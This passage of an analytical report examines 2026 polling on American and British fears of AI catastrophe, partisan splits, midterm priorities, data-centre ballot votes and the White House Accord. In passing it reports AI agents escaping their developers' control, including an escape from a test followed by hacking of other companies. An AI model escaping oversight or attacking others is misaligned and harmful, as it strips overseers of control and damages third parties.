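Pollsters soon asked about the danger, and their results suggest widespread concern. Politico's poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A CBS News poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

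But many Americans were worried about AI before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In early summer 2026, a poll for the magazine The Argument found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What people answered about | Result |
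|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Opt-in online panel | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
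| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults, random telephone sample | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The first two polls show how much the wording and the sample matter. The share calling disaster likely was 26 points lower in early summer than in the previous October, although nothing had happened in between to reassure so many people. "Destroy" may suggest ruin rather than the death of every human being, and registered voters differ somewhat from all adults. This gap is larger than any change Coxon could reasonably have caused, so comparing a September figure with an older one from a different questionnaire could appear to show almost any shift in opinion.

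The 63% also depends on which answers are counted. It combines 17% who said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Without the last group, the headline figure would have been 37%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster might well call the risk moderate but would not say disaster was likely, so Politico's 63% and Yahoo's 53% don't measure the same belief.

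Quinnipiac's 73% figure measures worry about a possibility. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of the same respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Coxon warned mainly about systems escaping control, which was the less common fear even after three weeks of headlines.

The results of polls on the pace of AI development depend just as much on the options offered. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. When Politico offered a choice between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. Most of the public seems to want a slower pace, and a smaller group wants a halt.

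### Before and after

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked both before and after Coxon's resignation whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that 55% expected more harm. In September, after the escapes, the letter and the resignation, 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times.

The margin of error for the change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March and gave a margin of 3.3 points, which accounts for weighting. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points. The observed fall was 2 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 6.7 points and a rise of 2.7.

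A large rise in this kind of worry is therefore very unlikely, but the polls could have missed a modest effect. Suppose a third of American adults heard Coxon's warning and it changed the minds of one in ten of them, which would be a good result in a message test. The national figure would rise by about 3 points, too little for two polls of this size to detect reliably.

Quinnipiac's earlier data show a clear change. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found a similar rise on its own version of the question, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and that survey also came out before Coxon resigned. Much of the shift against AI happened while warnings like Sharma's were reaching an audience a small fraction the size of Coxon's.

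Fear about jobs is a more likely cause of that shift. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 polls. Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%. Neither result proves that fear about jobs caused the gloom, but both series moved in the same direction over the same period.

Concern rose much earlier on Pew's question. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. The rise followed ChatGPT's release and spanned the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement. Pew conducted its June 2026 poll before the events of July and September, so the poll can serve as a baseline but can't measure their effect.

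Views on the pace of development had also formed before September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% from a February survey. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and got about two thirds. In the autumn, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which recruits its panel at random, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but the autumn figure is no higher than the spring figures.

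### New belief or new attention?

This suggests that September brought much more new attention than new belief. Tens of millions of people saw the same warning, senators commented on it, and at least four polling teams asked about AI within about two weeks. But the belief that AI might be catastrophic was already common. Even if we ignore the differences in wording and attribute the whole gap between Yahoo's 53% and Politico's 63% to Coxon's post, 53 of the 63 points were already there eleven months earlier.

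Quinnipiac's repeated question doesn't rule out that some people changed their minds about AI risk, because it is about daily life, and a person can expect AI to be useful at work next year and also think it might kill everyone later. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on a poll from 18 to 21 September, provides some evidence of growing worry. YouGov's panel is opt-in, but that matters less for a trend than for a single figure, provided that the panel and the questions stay the same.

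Even if concern rose in late September, that would still not show that Coxon was the cause. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were also calling for slower development by the time Politico's poll came out, and newspapers were reporting new details of the Hugging Face attack. Pollsters could partly separate these influences by asking people which warnings they had heard, though worried people may remember warnings better.

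YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race would be the best measure of whether belief in the extreme outcome had spread. The figure was 43% in June 2025, two years after the wave of attention in 2023. If two polls of 1,100 people each were taken shortly before and after 8 September, a change of more than about 4 points would be hard to attribute to chance. YouGov asked a similar question in early 2026 and found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but this is a poor substitute because respondents could have been thinking about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

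Concern about extinction fell by ten points in the twenty months after the 2023 pause letter, once the news had moved on, which is a reason to check the polls again later. If the worry of September 2026 came mostly from headlines, it should also fade by 2027, whereas worry caused by what AI systems can now do should last, or return each time another system escapes.

### Britain and the rest of the world

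Britain seems to have followed a similar path. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons directly about extinction in *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life is realistic or unrealistic* (2026). Shortly afterwards, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in concern and linked the subject to that week's warnings. By late October, more ordinary concerns stood out. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* names privacy and trust, and notes that half of Britons still used AI every week.

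Evidence from other countries is mostly about officials and news coverage. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late". Within a day, 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported the employees' letter to Chinese readers in *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026). In the headline, the employees ask the United States to slow its AI development, which is a simpler and stronger request than the one they made.

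No comparable before-and-after poll seems to exist for China, India or continental Europe. The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey offers a partial baseline for France, Germany and Poland. Until somebody repeats that survey, the finding that attention grew faster than belief applies only to the United States, with weaker evidence from Britain.

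## Party division, voting and policy, autumn 2026

Polls before the midterm elections on 3 November 2026 found that most American voters were worried about AI, but far fewer had AI in mind when they chose a candidate.

### Believing it and ranking it

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain also reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2%, or roughly 60 people, who thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two, though with rounding the share could be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

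People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority. About 7% of them did (2 in every 27), compared with about 5% of the others (4 in every 73). If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of voters would have given both (27% of 6%), which can't be distinguished from the 2% who did after rounding. Most of the voters who prioritised AI, perhaps two thirds, didn't think extinction was likely, and were presumably thinking of jobs, children or data centres.

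The poll's headline goes too far in describing the quarter as people who "don't care", since someone who ranks AI third, behind rent and health care, would count as not caring. A vote is also a poor way to express a worry when the candidates don't seem to differ on it. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Even a frightened voter has no reason to choose between the parties on that basis if he or she thinks neither would prevent a catastrophe.

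In the same survey, Pew Research Center asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9% and immigration with 7%. AI was below 4%, the smallest share Pew listed. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports an April survey of senior congressional staff in which 6% named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation.

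### Did September change the ranking?

In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). More people named the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). The five shares add up to 337%, so the average person named at least three issues. AI's 35% is much higher than the 6% in The Argument's poll, but the difference shows only that people name more issues when pollsters let them.

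When polls allowed only one answer, most voters chose an issue other than AI. *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished the day before the election. The cost of living was the top issue for 48% of registered voters, democratic norms for 26% and immigration for 13%. The remaining 13% includes every other issue and people who weren't sure, so at most about one voter in eight can have put AI first. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports similar results from the AP Voter Poll on election day, in which about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy.

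No pollster seems to have asked the same question about AI's priority both before and after September, so the share of voters who put AI near the top may have doubled or may not have changed. Even if it had doubled from 6%, AI would still have been far behind the economy, which 84% of registered voters called very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

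Voters gave data centres a surprisingly high priority. In Gallup's poll of 1 to 19 October, 30% of registered voters said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for Iran, EconoTimes reports. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50% each for the economy and health care, apparently from the same poll. A voter who wants more data centres could also call them extremely important, so Gallup's 30% may include supporters. Reuters/Ipsos asked specifically about limiting construction, and 42% of registered voters called that very important or the most important issue. 38% said the same about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, an issue Republican campaigns have emphasised for years.

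Jain thinks voters' priorities could change quickly if the danger became real, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022, after the Supreme Court ended that right. The comparison is reasonable, though abortion already had large organisations on both sides that could turn anger into votes. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make people treat AI as urgent.

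### How the parties changed places

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults and found the parties equally likely to feel this way. The share of all Americans who felt this way barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so Republicans must have become less worried as Democrats became more worried.

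Almost all the change in concern about extinction was among liberals. YouGov found little difference between liberals and conservatives in 2023, but by 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely to be concerned that AI would end humanity. Two polls from late September, one by YouGov and one by AP-NORC, found even wider gaps on other questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults.

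| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans |
| YouGov | 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
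| YouGov | 18 to 21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans |

The last two gaps, of 24 and 22 points, are far too large to be due to chance. But each was measured only once, so they can't show whether the parties moved further apart in September. YouGov reported that concerns about AI were rising quickly, but concern could rise among Americans as a whole without changing the gap between the parties. Only the two YouGov figures on extinction in the table form a trend, and they compare ideologies rather than parties.

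In YouGov's September poll, 45% of independents thought AI's risks were very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, which suggests that the party gap isn't simply the result of unusual alarm among Democrats. The 24-point gap is well below the roughly 35 points that the parties reached on climate change, and a majority of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

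### Why Democrats became more worried

President Trump is the obvious possible cause of the party division over AI. He returned to office in January 2025, promoted AI as a matter of national competition and reversed earlier federal oversight. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll, which ranks companies by reputation, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. By 2026 Republicans had become more favourable, and Democrats had almost no favourable view left. The newspaper connects the change with the new administration.

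On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. YouGov began its interviews four days later, so the remark may have lowered the Republican figure a little. It can't have created the gap, because The Washington Times had already described the split over AI companies in May.

A president's position can divide the public by persuading supporters or by putting off opponents. On the extinction question, liberals moved by 19 points and conservatives by one, which seems to favour the second explanation. But conservatives may have been subject to two influences that cancelled out. AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and some escaped their developers' control. That might have worried conservatives too if their own leader hadn't been telling them that AI was a national triumph.

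Statements by Democratic leaders are a weaker explanation. Bernie Sanders and Chris Van Hollen called for a halt or a slowdown, but Republican voters also heard warnings from Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon on their own side. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change suggests that calls to action from Democrats can make Republicans more sceptical. If that had happened with AI, conservative concern about extinction should have fallen, but it didn't fall. The politicians' statements after Coxon's resignation also came too late to explain a gap already visible in the spring.

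Distrust of technology companies probably matters more, but it is hard to separate from dislike of Trump. Democrats may dislike AI companies because they have drawn close to the president, or they may dislike the president's AI policy because it favours companies they already distrusted. An experiment could help by describing the same AI company to everyone and telling a random half that its chief executive advises the White House. If Democrats in that half worried more about the company's technology than other Democrats did, the connection with Trump would explain some of their worry.

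Some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that in October, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. People are often gloomier when the other party is in power. Opinion about regulators seems to follow the same pattern. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats (The Next Web, 2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt about the government's ability to regulate AI as a change. Democrats have traditionally been the party of regulation, so they probably doubt the people in charge rather than regulation itself.

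All this evidence depends on timing, and several things changed at once in 2025. On balance, Trump's return and the companies' closeness to him best explain why the parties switched positions. If so, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president who promoted AI.

### Rules that both parties still accept

The parties disagree much less about what the government should do. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers, with similar shares in each party. The parties also agreed about promoting innovation. Respondents to such questions can call both safety and innovation very important without choosing between them, as legislators may have to.

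Quinnipiac University Poll asked a tougher question. It asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and found 86% in favour and 9% opposed. Support this broad must cross party lines. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, and all of the 14% who didn't express support were Republicans, 16 of every 30 Republicans would still have supported the standards. The true share is almost certainly much higher.

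The parties differed more on reducing AI's environmental harm and on competing with other countries. If campaigners in the United States used the environmental message that came first in Social Change Lab's British trial, they would be leading with one of the few aims on which Democrats and Republicans clearly disagree.

People who agree on a principle may still divide over a bill identified with one party. So far, though, neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. That is close to the 36% who approved of his overall performance in another AP-NORC poll that autumn, so many people were probably judging the president rather than any particular AI policy.

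### Rival money and a lost primary

The AI industry and its critics both spent money on the elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate state rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which two former members of Congress set up to support candidates who favour AI safety rules, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. These figures are not final spending totals, but Leading the Future had far more money from the start.

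Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. His loss does not by itself show that voters rejected AI safety or that industry spending decided the result.

The defeat is weak evidence for either. Bores had several well-known rivals, and it's impossible to know how he would have done without the advertisements. Some of the committee's early attacks concerned his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. That suggests the committee doubted that Democratic voters would turn against someone for regulating AI. Even if the advertisements changed no votes, the money may have deterred other legislators from sponsoring such laws by showing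 them that they might face well-funded opposition.

Counting how many of each group's candidates won in November would not be enough to show whether voters care about AI, because a group can win nearly all its races by backing incumbents in safe seats. A fairer test would compare close races in which a group spent heavily with similar races in which it spent nothing. Even if the spending had a clear effect, that would show only that advertising works, unless the advertisements were about AI.

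Large donations also carry a risk for both sides. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 93% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans thought it was inappropriate for billionaires to give tens of millions of dollars to influence elections. An AI safety group that depends on one company's money could face the same complaint, although most voters probably don't know who paid for the advertisements they saw.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

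The local ballot measures of 3 November are better evidence of public opposition, because people voted on a question about the industry itself. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict data-centre construction, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

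These results show that people opposed data centres at the ballot box as well as in polls. They don't show how the whole country would vote, because measures usually reach the ballot in places where residents are already angry. Still, national opinion makes the near-sweep less surprising. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. If opinion in most towns was close to the national average, the industry would have lost almost everywhere, even in places with no history of protest.

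The results can't measure concern about AI catastrophe. Every one of these measures could win the vote of someone who has never heard of superintelligence, or of someone who thinks AI will cure cancer but doesn't want a data centre nearby. Exit polls in the same towns could have measured that concern by asking voters whether they would support a limit on training more powerful systems, wherever the data centres were.

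The measures may still affect policy on AI risk indirectly. In April, very few congressional staff expected AI or data centres to matter to voters. After November, politicians in both parties had evidence that people would turn out to vote against something the AI industry wanted. That gives legislators a reason to look tough on AI companies, but not necessarily to support safety tests, which would not lower electricity bills.

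### From "hoax" to an accord

Federal policy changed between Coxon's resignation and the election. On 29 September, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind. A poll question about "superintelligence" may now make some people think of an ordinary chatbot.

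On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The first firm dates followed on 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

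An outside auditor could find problems that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. How much that helps depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish, and on what happens when a company ignores the findings. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that breaks one doesn't risk a fine, though it does risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

Some states have gone further. Bores's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in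 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Trump moved from dismissing the dangers of AI to talking about managing them, though his tone kept changing. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He seems willing to accept promises that companies make to the White House but not laws that would bind them, which would reconcile the two statements.

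### What moved the White House

Public opinion alone can't explain the timing, because it stayed roughly constant. Large majorities wanted an AI regulator in 2023 and still wanted safety rules in 2026, yet the federal government did very little for most of that period. That support could have made the sudden change easier. The approaching election might explain the timing, since Trump's approval was low and data centres were unpopular, but the Accord doesn't address electricity bills, and few voters ranked AI itself as a high priority. The administration also kept going after the election, when it had less need to please voters.

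Company insiders have a stronger claim. The July letter asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development, and Coxon's resignation three weeks before the Accord brought senators from both parties into the argument. But Trump used the word "hoax" six days after Coxon resigned, so the resignation evidently didn't persuade him at once. The companies' leaders may have mattered more, because an accord of this kind needs their agreement, and by mid-September several of them were publicly calling for slower development. They also had an interest in voluntary commitments, which could weaken the case for a law.

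The security incidents fit the content of the policy best. Safety teams, audits and internal controls are sensible responses to AI agents that escape a test and hack other companies, as OpenAI's did in July. These measures would do little about unemployment or loneliness among teenagers. Putting the director of national intelligence in charge also suggests that the administration saw AI largely as a security problem. However, the Accord came more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and in the middle of that period the president was still denying the larger danger. Illinois had also already required audits, so officials could have thought of them without the escape.

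The most likely explanation is that the incidents gave officials a specific problem, the insiders made it embarrassing to ignore, and the companies offered a solution that required little of the president. Public opinion made that solution safe to accept. This explanation is inferred from a few dates and would be wrong if, for instance, the White House had begun negotiating before 8 September. Drafts of the Accord and records of meetings with the companies could show when negotiations began.

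Trump's change of position also offers a way to test how much Republicans take their views on AI from him. In AP-NORC's September poll, which finished interviewing the day before he signed the Accord, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If many more Republicans give that answer to the same question in 2027, while the responses of Democrats and independents have hardly changed, Trump's shift would be a plausible cause.
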